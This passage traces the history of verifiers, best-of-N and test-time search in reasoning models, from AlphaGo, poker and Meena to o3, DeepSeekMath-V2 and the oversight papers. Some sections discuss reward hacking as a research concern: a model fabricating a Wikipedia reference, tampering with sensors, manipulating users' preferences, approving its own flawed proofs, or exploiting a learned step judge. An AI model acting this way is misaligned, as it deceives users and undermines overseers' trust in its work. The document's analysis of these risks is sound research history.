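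The last row shows the next model, o3, which did not use that hand-built strategy. A later version of o3 scored 395.64 on the six IOI problems with 50 submissions per problem, enough for gold. The model ran its own programs during its chain of thought. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' outputs. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning had made the hand-built strategy unnecessary.

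OpenAI still used some selection with o3. It drew 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most test-time compute. This is best-of-N with compute as the score, so it needs no trained verifier. Presumably it works because longer attempts include more checking. o3 also had more reinforcement learning and fresher training data than o1-ioi. OpenAI reported no score for o3 with o1-ioi's strategy, which might have helped o3 too.

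Other developers continued to select among generated candidates. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Their method closely resembles the o1-ioi strategy. It generates many programs, clusters them by behaviour, ranks the clusters and submits from them in turn.

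*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026) describes a recipe that relies more on training, combining synthetic reasoning examples with reinforcement learning on rewards from running code. At test time, the models use repeated rounds of refinement. The paper reports results for the 2025 and 2026 contests.

### A verifier trained on proofs

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek trained a verifier and used it as a training reward. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted a model that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary prose, but models trained on final answers often produced invalid proofs and then judged them valid.

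The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored the first batch of proofs. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

The verifier could still give a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. The researchers therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score, and used its grade as a multiplier in the verifier's reward. The average grade for the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier itself assigned those grades, so they may be inflated.

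The generator's reward combined the proof with the generator's own assessment of it:

reward = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the score it predicted) × (meta-verifier's grade for its critique).

A generator that writes a worthless proof and claims full marks gets 0. If it writes the same proof but correctly explains why the proof fails, it gets up to 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1, so the generator does best by finding and fixing faults before it answers. Without this training, the generator tended to approve its own proofs even when the separate verifier easily found mistakes. A model that checks its work inside its chain of thought, as o3 does, may therefore not check it strictly.

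Shao and colleagues took on the extra computation of retraining the verifier, which the R1 team had avoided. As the generator improved, they had the verifier write many critiques of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checked every critique that reported a fault. If enough of the critiques giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If none held up, it scored 1, and unclear cases went to experts or were thrown away. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labels.

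At test time, the final model started by writing 64 proofs and checking each one 64 times, which produced 4,096 critiques for a single problem. It then took the 64 highest-scoring proofs, paired each with eight critiques, and wrote a refined proof for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. Graded by human experts, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and got 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human scored 90.

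If the checks were independent, a flaw with a 90% chance of escaping each one would pass all 64 about once in 850 times, but a flaw the verifier can't detect would pass every time. The expert grades suggest that such undetectable flaws were uncommon on these problems. The proofs of the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and where the model failed, it usually identified real faults in its own proof. The researchers did not publish a run of the same search with a weaker verifier, so how much the verifier contributed to the medal is unknown.

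### Parallel modes in commercial products

Companies also sell or advertise systems that make several attempts at one question in parallel. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) distinguishes serial test-time compute, which lengthens a single chain of thought, from parallel test-time compute, which produces several chains and chooses among them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA using the compute of 256 samples and a learned scoring model, and the gains continued past the point where majority voting stopped helping. Voting had barely improved o1's score on the same questions, which suggests that a trained scorer can find correct answers that a vote misses. Anthropic did not offer the parallel method in the model it released, so customers could not buy the system that scored 84.8%.

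According to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, an online summary of the launch, Anthropic used the same method on AIME and a similar one on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. The R2E-Gym experiment, which combined tests with a learned verifier, is a public example of that sort of scaffold.

OpenAI sells GPT-5 Pro, which the *GPT-5 system card* describes as the ordinary GPT-5 thinking model run in a setting that uses parallel test-time compute. The card does not explain how this setting turns several attempts into one answer. A learned scorer, a vote, or a model that reads all the attempts and writes a new answer would each fit the description.

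OpenAI treated its safety results for the ordinary model as a good guide to the Pro version and did not rerun the tests in the parallel setting. Best-of-N can make any given answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample. With N = 16, a harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 samples could therefore appear as often as once in 625 if the scorer favoured it. A scorer that penalised harmful answers would make them rarer. Without knowing N or the selection method, outsiders cannot judge how well the single-sample results apply to the Pro version.

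Direct comparisons of standard and Pro modes are rare. The Decoder's *OpenAI paper reveals three GPT-5.6 Pro models breaking with single top-tier strategy* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro completed 31.5% of the long scientific analyses in a benchmark without error, compared with 28.7% for standard Sol. That gain is modest if Pro mode uses several times the compute, as parallel work normally would.

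OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, offers Astra Pro to some subscribers, but its benchmark tables have no column for it. In October the company began letting eligible subscribers send one request to several agents at once, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users*. Users can inspect the results when the agents finish, and if they compare the results themselves, they are doing the verifier's job.

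### Missing comparisons

A new release usually changes the training data, the amount of reinforcement learning and the tools together, so a better score cannot be credited to any one of them. OpenAI's IOI scores of 213 and 156 points are an exception, because they compare two ways of choosing from the same pool of programs. The comparison of Sol with Sol Pro comes fairly close to isolating a single change. Both comparisons concern selection at test time. None of these documents reports an equivalent comparison for training, which would require two copies of a large model, one rewarded by a trained verifier and the other by an answer key.

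The Astra announcement reports one result that bears on selection. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. The four-attempt figures measure coverage, so a perfect selector would have gained 11 points for Astra and 13 for Sol. If all tasks had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have covered 96% of them, so its failures evidently recurred on the same tasks.

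Companies also choose which scores to publish. According to a note under Astra's benchmark tables, each score is the maximum at any effort setting. Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result, for the same reason that best-of-N inflates a verifier's score. If five settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error of about 2 points, the highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, nearly the whole gap between Sol and Sol Pro.

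Developers are even less likely to disclose failures. DeepSeek's account of abandoning PRMs and tree search is unusual, since a developer that tries a trained verifier and gives up has little reason to announce it. A developer that relies on one has a commercial reason to keep it secret. OpenAI has said almost nothing about how it rewards its models during training, which is consistent with either case.

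## What the papers say about their own motives

Companies that release reasoning models seldom explain why they chose a method, but researchers usually do in their papers. Most of what verifier researchers have said about their aims is in five papers from OpenAI and DeepMind. The two papers on step labels both cite *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation then working on AI tools for reviewing scientific literature.

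| Paper | Stated motive | Main predecessors cited | Authors shared with earlier papers in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Training on what people want, partly out of long-term worry about misaligned AI | Two 2019 projects that trained summarizers on human judgments | (first in the table) |
| Cobbe and colleagues, October 2021 | Better scaling on multi-step reasoning | Nichols and colleagues; Shen and colleagues | None of 12 |
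| Nakano and colleagues, December 2021 | Better long answers, with sources that people can check | Stiennon and colleagues | 2 of 18 with Stiennon, 6 with Cobbe |
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | Catching errors that simple checks miss | Cobbe, Nakano, Ought | None of 9 |
| Lightman and colleagues, 2023 | More reliable reward models, and the safety advantages of step labels | Uesato, Cobbe, Ought | 3 of 10, all on both the Cobbe and Nakano papers |

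In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI sorted earlier work by how researchers had used the reward model. They cited the summarization paper and WebGPT for reinforcement learning, and Nichols, Shen and Cobbe, who had worked on a storytelling game and maths word problems, for best-of-N. The summarization and WebGPT teams, also at OpenAI, had used best-of-N too.

### Summaries and cited answers

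Stiennon and colleagues give two slightly different accounts of their motive. In the introduction, they attribute the methods "in part" to longer-term concerns about AI systems that do not do what people want. In their closing discussion of broader impacts, they describe the research as "primarily" motivated by the benefits of aligning algorithms with their designers' preferences, which include ordinary commercial ones. Their example is YouTube, whose recommendations promoted click-bait because they optimised a crude measure. NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, required a statement of broader impact that year, so the second passage alone would be weak evidence of motive, but the requirement did not apply to the introduction.

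OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, places the project within the company's safety work, but also gives a short-term aim of testing whether human feedback could improve performance on useful tasks. The long-term argument is about oversight. Anyone can spot a bad summary by reading the original post, and the harm is small, but as AI systems take on more important work, their mistakes will be harder to see and will do more harm. The researchers were therefore especially interested in tasks whose results people can't easily evaluate, and suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate them.

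Nakano and colleagues begin with a more practical motive. They write that systems that answer questions in a paragraph could become one of the main ways people learn about the world, but in 2021 these systems were still far behind humans. The interest in oversight shows in the requirement to quote sources and in the acknowledgements, which credit Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with suggesting the project and Dario Amodei with suggesting work on factual inaccuracy. Christiano had led the team behind the summarization paper, which Amodei coauthored.

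The WebGPT paper separates two kinds of false statement. Training encourages some, such as common misconceptions that a model picks up from human text, and unlimited data would not remove them. Others, including most invented facts, happen because the model falls short of its training objective. The paper also proposes debate, in which models look for evidence both for and against a claim, because labellers might be swayed by one-sided sources. WebGPT could only run searches and follow links, but a more capable model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and reinforcement learning would probably reward this.

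In these two papers, concern about oversight explains the reward model much better than it explains the use of best-of-N. The summarization researchers used best-of-N mainly to compare scoring methods. Nakano and colleagues treated it as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which they left out of their main evaluations for simplicity.

### A verifier paper with no safety argument

Cobbe and colleagues write that the slow improvement of larger models "strongly motivates the search for methods with more favorable scaling laws". In the "Why it matters" section of its announcement, OpenAI mentions only that AI was still weak at multi-step reasoning that schoolchildren find easy.

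The closest either paper comes to discussing oversight is a few remarks about readability. The researchers chose solutions written in ordinary sentences partly because people can interpret them more easily than bare formulas. They also note that a verifier that scores every token lets a reader see where its confidence rises or falls. They present both as useful features and draw no conclusion about supervising AI.

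The GSM8K paper names two precursors for choosing among a model's answers, the storytelling ranker of Nichols and colleagues and the formula ranker of Shen and colleagues. Leo Gao, one of the storytelling paper's three authors, gave feedback on the GSM8K paper, which may explain why the storytelling ranker is mentioned. The references include no reranking work from speech recognition or translation, and no research on AI safety. They also omit OpenAI's own summarization paper from a year earlier, in which a trained model picked the best of up to 2,048 samples.

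Ignorance can't explain that last omission, because six of the GSM8K paper's twelve authors (Cobbe, Kosaraju, Hilton, Nakano, Hesse and Schulman) also wrote WebGPT, which came out two months later and follows the summarization paper closely. WebGPT doesn't cite the GSM8K paper either, though both use trained scorers and best-of-N. The lack of citations to speech and translation work is therefore weak evidence that the authors had never heard of it.

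The other authors came from the Codex project, and only Hesse belonged to both groups. OpenAI credits the announcement to Cobbe, Kosaraju and Schulman, who were all from the WebGPT side. That makes it plausible that the verifier grew out of work on reward models, though an author list does not show who had which idea.

The omission of safety is a little more revealing, because OpenAI was making that argument elsewhere at the time. A month earlier it had released *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), about a model that summarizes sections of a book and then summarizes the summaries. The subtitle describes the work as scaling human oversight for tasks that are difficult to evaluate. Some of the verifier researchers also knew the subject well enough to have made a safety case for verifiers. Schulman had co-written a prominent 2016 paper on safety problems in AI, and Hilton had just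 co-written TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

But a safety case would have been awkward in a paper about school arithmetic, where every answer can be checked against an answer key. Its absence shows that the researchers thought better performance was enough to justify a verifier, but not what else they hoped verifiers might be good for.

### Ought's argument for supervising process

Ought's essay describes a spectrum of ways to build systems. At one end, developers adjust every part of a system based on how well the whole performs, as when a game-playing program learns from wins and losses. At the other, they judge each part by whether it does the right thing for an understandable reason. Engineers' confidence in the James Webb Space Telescope came from this second approach, since they had no record of similar launches to learn from but understood its plan and modules well. Stuhlmüller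 and Byun place WebGPT in the middle because it had a fixed sequence of human-like steps but learned its search strategies from ratings of the final answers.

The essay gives two reasons to prefer the process end. The first is about which tasks AI becomes good at. The result of a video recommendation is known within seconds, while the result of a policy or a long-range forecast takes decades. Training on outcomes will therefore make AI good at holding people's attention and persuading them long before it can help with government. If people can break a long task into short steps that they know how to judge, AI can learn the steps without waiting for the result.

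The second reason is safety. Any measurable outcome only approximates what people want, and it can't fully separate what seems good from what is good. A weak system can't exploit the difference, but a strong enough one may find it easier to tamper with a sensor or corrupt an institution than to do the job, and training on outcomes rewards it for taking the easier route. If nobody trains on the outcome measure, the system gains nothing by gaming it. Stuhlmüller and Byun call this "safety by construction".

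They acknowledge an opposing pressure. Developers can nearly always raise a given score by training the whole system on it, but its parts then no longer make sense separately. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems and abandoned them for higher scores. The safety argument also assumes that people can understand a system by understanding its parts, which gets harder when there are thousands of them.

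A PRM carries out only a small part of this programme, because it supervises the steps a model writes down and doesn't make the network any less opaque. Uesato and colleagues warn that the written steps may not match the model's internal reasoning, and that this matters most when the model might be deceptive.

### DeepMind's reasons

Uesato and colleagues credit the essay and similar informal discussions for the distinction, and describe their own paper as, to their knowledge, the first to test it empirically. Uesato had commented on a draft of the essay, and Ought thanked both him and Christiano for discussions, so the citation is not an independent endorsement.

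The team counted wrong final answers and faulty reasoning separately because, "from a safety perspective", they cared most about errors that an easy check would miss. A tutoring program can automatically filter out solutions with wrong answers, but it can't easily filter out one that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, which would confuse a student.

They also describe a danger that their experiment could not test. An assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction could do well by serving their wishes, or by nudging them towards wishes that are easier to serve. If people instead rate each action on its merits when the assistant takes it, a later shift in their tastes adds nothing to that action's reward. The assistant might still change people's tastes by accident, but training would not push it to. The alternative, watching for manipulation and penalising it,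 works only when somebody notices the manipulation.

A model has no such incentive in arithmetic, so training on answers and training on steps have much the same effect. The researchers expected the two to diverge more in other domains, and noted that using GSM8K prevented them from studying some safety problems. They recommended training on outcomes where a reliable and complete measure exists and on process where it does not. They also acknowledged that training on process requires more human understanding. A program can improve a chip layout using measurements of power and area, but judging each design decision takes an expert.

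### The negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues also appealed to developers' self-interest. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. A high tax discourages adoption, because companies are under pressure to release their most capable model. If the safer method performs better, the tax is negative, and developers will adopt it for its performance and get the safety as a by-product. The PRM's lead over the ORM on the MATH problems makes the tax about minus 6 points.

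The argument needs step labels to improve both performance and safety, but the experiments test only performance. The researchers graded each solution a verifier picked by its final answer alone. They did not measure whether the PRM's picks had sounder reasoning, as the DeepMind team had done, though the difference DeepMind found was too small to be conclusive. For safety they rely on argument, citing Ought for the claim that process supervision is "inherently safer" because it rewards good reasoning directly. It is hard to say what badly aligned reasoning would look like in an algebra problem, where the worst flaw in a solution is normally a mistake.

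A defender could reply that the safety benefit needs no experiment if it follows from the design, and that the real unknown was whether accuracy would suffer. The researchers also wrote that nobody knew how far the results would generalize beyond maths. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the alignment tax as negative "at least in the math domain".

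The reply works for supervision by people but much less well for supervision by a PRM, whose flaws a generator can learn to exploit in training, as *VeriGate* (2026) also warns. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that rewarding answers with a rule-based check removes an opaque, easily gamed scorer, and that a PRM brings it back at every step. Ought objects that outcome measures are stand-ins that a capable system will learn to exploit, and this applies to a learned judge of steps as well. Best-of-N with a fixed generator optimizes too weakly against the PRM to reveal much of this exploitation.

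Another objection is that only the PRM needed paid labellers, so it would have been odd if their work had not improved accuracy. Lightman and colleagues have a good answer, which is that most problems outside school maths have no answer key, so a person would have to read the whole solution to judge it. Confirming that a solution is wrong then means finding a mistake, and marking the first one takes little extra work. They had their labellers stop at the first mistake partly to keep the cost of labelling steps comparable to the cost of labelling whole solutions.

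Their forecast about adoption has a mixed record among developers who disclose their training. DeepSeek dropped PRMs while developing R1 but later trained a verifier for proofs, which roughly fits the DeepMind advice. Their forecast about performance is also open to dispute. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning, re-examines the common belief that learning from outcomes is fundamentally harder than learning from individual steps, which had led to heavy spending on step labels.

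### Motives written after the results

Researchers usually write an introduction after they know their results, and for a particular audience. Cobbe was a lead author of both the 2021 and 2023 papers, but the vocabulary changed between them. The 2021 paper calls solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning "false positives" and treats them as a nuisance in the training labels. The 2023 paper calls them "misaligned behavior". The 2021 announcement presents recognising mistakes as a step towards more general AI, while the 2023 announcement presents reducing them as a step towards "aligned AGI".

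Cobbe and the two colleagues who worked on both papers may have come to see the problem differently after reading Ought and Uesato. The team had also changed, and its new authors included Jan Leike, who had co-written a 2018 research agenda on aligning AI through reward models. Or the safety language may have been a new description of work they would have done anyway. The published texts don't show which of these explanations is right.

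A motive deserves more weight when it made the experiment more expensive or changed what the researchers measured. By this standard, the DeepMind paper offers the strongest evidence of an oversight aim, because the researchers paid raters to find errors that did not affect the headline score. WebGPT's quoted sources are nearly as strong evidence, although users of a question-answering product would want them too. The 2023 step labels are ambiguous evidence. They were expensive and suit an oversight aim, but the researchers also expected them to raise accuracy, which is what they reported.

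Acknowledgements are less open to this kind of reframing, because they mostly record who helped. Stiennon and colleagues thank Geoffrey Irving, who later joined the DeepMind study, for guidance on earlier versions of their project. Nakano and colleagues thank Stuhlmüller and Christiano, and Lightman and colleagues thank Uesato. The people who wrote about oversight clearly read one another's work and advised one another. Cobbe and colleagues thank none of these four, although half of Cobbe's group was working on WebGPT, which Christiano was advising, at about the same time.

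## Game search, engineering practice and independent discovery

The researchers who wrote about oversight knew one another's work, but developers could have arrived at verifiers and best-of-N without it, through game search or ordinary engineering. Several teams also published trained rerankers within about a year of each other, so the method may not have depended on any one group's motives.

### How AlphaGo searched

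A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can try every line of play. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, narrowed the search with two neural networks (Silver, Huang et al., 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The policy network estimates how likely a strong player is to choose each move, so the search can concentrate on plausible ones. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search does not have to play every line to the end. The two networks correspond roughly to a generator and a verifier that scores unfinished solutions.

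AlphaGo combined the networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation has four steps:

1. The program follows moves down the tree of positions it has already examined. At each position it takes the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations that used the move. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has tried it.
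2. When the program reaches a new position, the policy network gives a probability to each legal move there.
3. The program evaluates the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, in which a small, fast model plays both sides to the end.
4. The program adds this evaluation to the average for every move on the path.

Suppose move A has P = 0.6, 11 visits and an average of 0.50, while move B has P = 0.3, two visits and an average of 0.48. If the bonus is exactly P/(1 + N), A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.58, so the program tries B next. The bonus shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search concentrates on moves with high averages. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most.

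The value network in DeepMind's AlphaGo at first memorised games, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share the same final result. Its error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. The GSM8K verifiers later memorised answers for a similar reason when they had few training problems.

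Variety among the candidates also mattered. DeepMind trained one policy network to imitate human players and improved a copy of it by reinforcement learning. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, but AlphaGo's search worked better with the original. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The generators in the GSM8K and WebGPT experiments also became less useful for selection as their samples became more alike.

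### How much search added

DeepMind played versions of AlphaGo with parts removed against each other, giving each five seconds per move on the same machine. On the Elo scale it used, a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without playouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
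| Search with the value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with playouts only | 1,457 |

By the Elo formula, AlphaGo's policy network alone would beat the full program about once in 2,700 games. It was rated below Crazy Stone, a commercial program with a rating of 1,929. But search guided only by playouts did no better than the network without search, so AlphaGo needed both trained networks and search. The value network, the part most like a verifier, added 474 Elo points.

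More hardware brought smaller gains. Increasing the number of GPUs from 8 to 280 and using 40 times as many CPUs raised the rating from 2,890 to 3,168, enough to win about 83% of games against the smaller setup.

The gap was wider still in AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 for the network alone. AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was rated 3,739. The AlphaGo results support the claim that a strong game program can be far weaker when it has to move instantly.

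### Training on what the search finds

A search can also improve the network that guides it. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call this expert iteration and test it on Hex, the board game that Jones later used to measure the trade between training and test-time compute. The "expert" is a tree search, which plays well but slowly. The "apprentice" is a neural network that plays quickly. Training repeats a loop:

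1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records which moves it prefers.
3. The apprentice learns to predict those preferences.
4. The improved apprentice guides the next round of searches, which makes the expert stronger.

In an early test, a search guided by the apprentice beat an unguided one in 97% of games, although consulting the network halved its speed. An unguided search with twice as many simulations beat the same opponent in only 56%. Better guidance improved play far more than extra search did, much as a better selector can help more than extra samples.

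Anthony and colleagues also trained one apprentice network on the move the search picked and another on how often the search visited each move. The two networks predicted the search's choices about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit counts show when two moves are almost equally good, so training on them puts less emphasis on choices that hardly matter.

AlphaGo Zero used nearly the same loop. For each position, its network outputs move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win. If π is the set of move probabilities that the search recommends and z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training minimises

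(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large parameters,

where the sum runs over the legal moves a. The squared term trains the network to judge positions, and the sum trains it to imitate the search. The strongest version played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. Afterwards the network without any search rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the 2015 AlphaGo searching on 176 graphics processors. Training had put into a single glance most of the strength that once took a large search.

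Training a language model on its highest-scoring answers follows the same logic, but the scores are less reliable. The rules of Go and Hex determine who won, so the game outcome z is never wrong. Language model developers usually have to score answers with an answer key, a set of tests or a learned judge, each of which can be wrong.

### Search in poker

Poker was harder to search than Go because players cannot see each other's cards. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) illustrates this with a small game. One player sees how a coin lands and can either sell the coin or play on. Selling earns 50 cents on heads and loses 50 cents on tails. If the first player plays on, an opponent guesses how the coin landed, winning a dollar if right and losing a dollar if wrong. The opponent's best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time. If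 the selling prices are swapped, the opponent should guess heads three-quarters of the time, although the guessing stage has not changed. A program that searched only the guessing stage therefore could not find the best strategy.

Their method computes a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, called a blueprint, and then works out a finer strategy during play for the part of the game it has reached. To keep the blueprint small, the program groups similar card situations and treats each group as one. In a simplified form of Texas hold'em, the researchers measured how much a perfect opponent could gain against the program, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. Lower is better:

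| Groups of card situations | Blueprint alone | Blueprint with the best search method |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 685 | 113 |
| 2,000 | 465 | 83 |
| 20,000 | 346 | 71 |

Making the blueprint 100 times finer halved the loss, while adding search cut it to a sixth. If the trend in the middle column continued, a blueprint without search would need about 180,000 times as many groups to match the 113 in the first row. That is a long extrapolation from three points, but it shows why poker researchers came to value search. The best method in the table lacks some of the theoretical guarantees of the safer ones.

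The technique was a key part of Libratus, the program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em in 2017. Two years earlier, Claudico, another program from the same university, had lost to professionals over 80,000 hands. Noam Brown, who worked on both, later joined OpenAI and helped build o1.

### What the builders of o1 recall

Brown has said several times that his belief in longer thinking came from games. In the 2024 Sequoia Capital podcast, he recalled that AlphaGo took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move immediately. He had joined OpenAI wanting to bring the same benefit to language models. The team discussed how to make a model notice its mistakes and try another approach, then decided to let it think for longer, at least as a baseline. The model then began to notice its mistakes and try other approaches without a special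 mechanism.

In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown said that in poker and other games, thinking before acting helped as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. In late 2021 he told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that a general way for language models to reason would take a long time to find. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought it might not be so hard. Brown learned only later that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem, so by his own account he strengthened an effort that had started without him.

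According to Brown, many of those colleagues saw reinforcement learning mainly as a way to get more from limited data, not to use more test-time compute. He became convinced of the approach around October or November 2023. Kowatek's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, a repost of a 2025 news article, also dates the breakthrough to 2023.

Recollections like these can become more favorable after a success, so a statement made before o1 carries more weight. Brown made one on a podcast from the AI company Imbue while he was still at FAIR, Meta's AI laboratory. He said that researchers were scaling up training while the cost of running a model stayed fixed, and that nobody yet had a truly general way to use extra computation at inference time. He spoke after working on Cicero, a program for the board game Diplomacy that Meta announced in late 2022, so OpenAI had published its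 GSM8K verifier at least a year earlier. Either Brown did not have that paper in mind, or he did not consider a verifier for school arithmetic general.

Hunter Lightman's recollections are harder to dismiss as loyalty to an old field, because he was the lead author of OpenAI's study of step labels. In the 2024 podcast he said that he had spent most of two and a half years trying to make models better at maths, and that his team had built "various different bespoke systems" for it. Then a model trained with the method behind o1 scored higher on the maths tests than any of them. In its chains of thought, the model would stop, notice an error and go back, which he had not expected from a program that predicts one token at a time.

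Lightman credited a general method rather than PRMs, though he would have had good reason to credit PRMs if they had been the decisive ingredient. But he did not name the bespoke systems or explain what supplied the reward in the general method, so either could have included a PRM. The interviewer acknowledged that the guests were limited in what they could say about how o1 worked.

A year later, Brown and two colleagues gave a similar account of the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Brown said the poker and Diplomacy programs had taken years and could each do only one thing, so the team preferred general techniques. Alex Wei, one of the colleagues, said the early progress had come on tasks that are hard to verify. The team did not use Lean,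 the proof checker, and former medallists graded the finished proofs. Training still required some way to judge the model's attempts, and an answer key could not do that for proofs. The team did not describe its reward, but a learned judge is a natural guess, since DeepSeek used one.

Brown's slides for a 2026 Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*, trace the history from poker through Go, chain of thought and majority voting to o1. Their text does not mention a trained verifier. A slide on verification covers only majority voting, which raised Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on MATH and stopped helping before 100 samples. Brown may have covered more aloud, since Liu's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a student's notes on the lecture, lists verification among the ways that reasoning models use extra computation.

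All of these speakers were describing their own or their employer's success. Sequoia's host recalled OpenAI pitching to the firm in 2021 and credited Brown with seeing the future. Brown's history naturally begins with games because he had spent his career on them, and someone with a different career might begin elsewhere. OpenAI's page for Lukasz Kaiser's 2025 talk, *Learning Powerful Models*, credits him with co-inventing reasoning models. Kaiser also co-wrote the GSM8K verifier paper with eleven others.

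Sutskever also worked on both sides of the supposed boundary between game search and oversight, co-authoring the 2016 AlphaGo paper and the 2023 study of step labels. One person can draw on both ideas, and a list of publications doesn't show which one influenced them at a given time.

### Sampling several replies and keeping one

Reranking could also have come from engineering practice, without any influence from work on games or oversight. In January 2020 Google presented Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that chose its replies by a method called sample-and-rank. The method samples N separate replies at a chosen temperature and returns the one with the highest probability under the model. Google used N = 20 and a temperature of 0.88. Its researchers preferred this to beam search, which tended to produce repetitive and dull replies.

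Sample-and-rank is best-of-N with the generator's own probability as the score. It needs no labels and no second model, and a programmer could add it to an existing chatbot in an afternoon. It probably worked for the same reason a small beam worked in translation. Twenty random samples are too few to include the odd outputs to which a model assigns the highest probability.

Google described LaMDA, Meena's successor, in January 2022. Google trained the model to rate its own candidate replies for quality and safety, and used these ratings instead of the model's probability to choose among them. The change was therefore an easy one for a team building a product. But OpenAI had already published its summarisation work, so LaMDA does not show that Google would have made the change without that example.

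The decoding tradition lacked a reason to make N large. Meena's 20 replies were already a lot for a live chatbot, whereas the GSM8K paper tested more than 400 samples per problem. Games offered a clear precedent for scaling up computation, though the GSM8K paper named two text rerankers, not a game program, as its precursors for choosing among answers.

### The order of discovery

| First public | Work | Candidates | What chose among them |
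|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | N-best lists in speech recognition | Short lists of sentences | Slower models of sound and grammar |
| 2000 | Collins's parse reranker | About 27 | Model trained on correct parses |
| January 2020 | Meena | 20 | The generator's own probability |
| September 2020 | OpenAI's summariser | Up to 2,048 | Reward model trained on human preferences |
| Late 2020 | Storytelling ranker | About 10 | Model trained on workers' choices |
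| July 2021 | Codex | 100 to 1,000 | Tests, or the generator's own probability |
| August 2021 | Neural translation reranker | 50 | Model trained to predict BLEU |
| September 2021 | *Generate & Rank* | 10 | Model trained on right and wrong formulas |
| October 2021 | GSM8K verifier | 100 | Model trained on an answer key |
| December 2021 | WebGPT | Up to 64 | Reward model trained on human preferences |
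| February 2022 | AlphaCode | Up to a million | Example tests and clustering |
| March 2022 | Self-consistency | 40 | Majority vote |
| November 2022 | DeepMind's maths study | 96 | ORM and PRM |

Between September 2020 and October 2021, five teams each published a neural network trained to choose among a model's outputs, which were summaries, stories, translations, formulas or arithmetic. Pretrained language models had just become good enough to write plausible candidates and to learn to judge them from modest amounts of data, so many groups could probably have developed the method around the same time.

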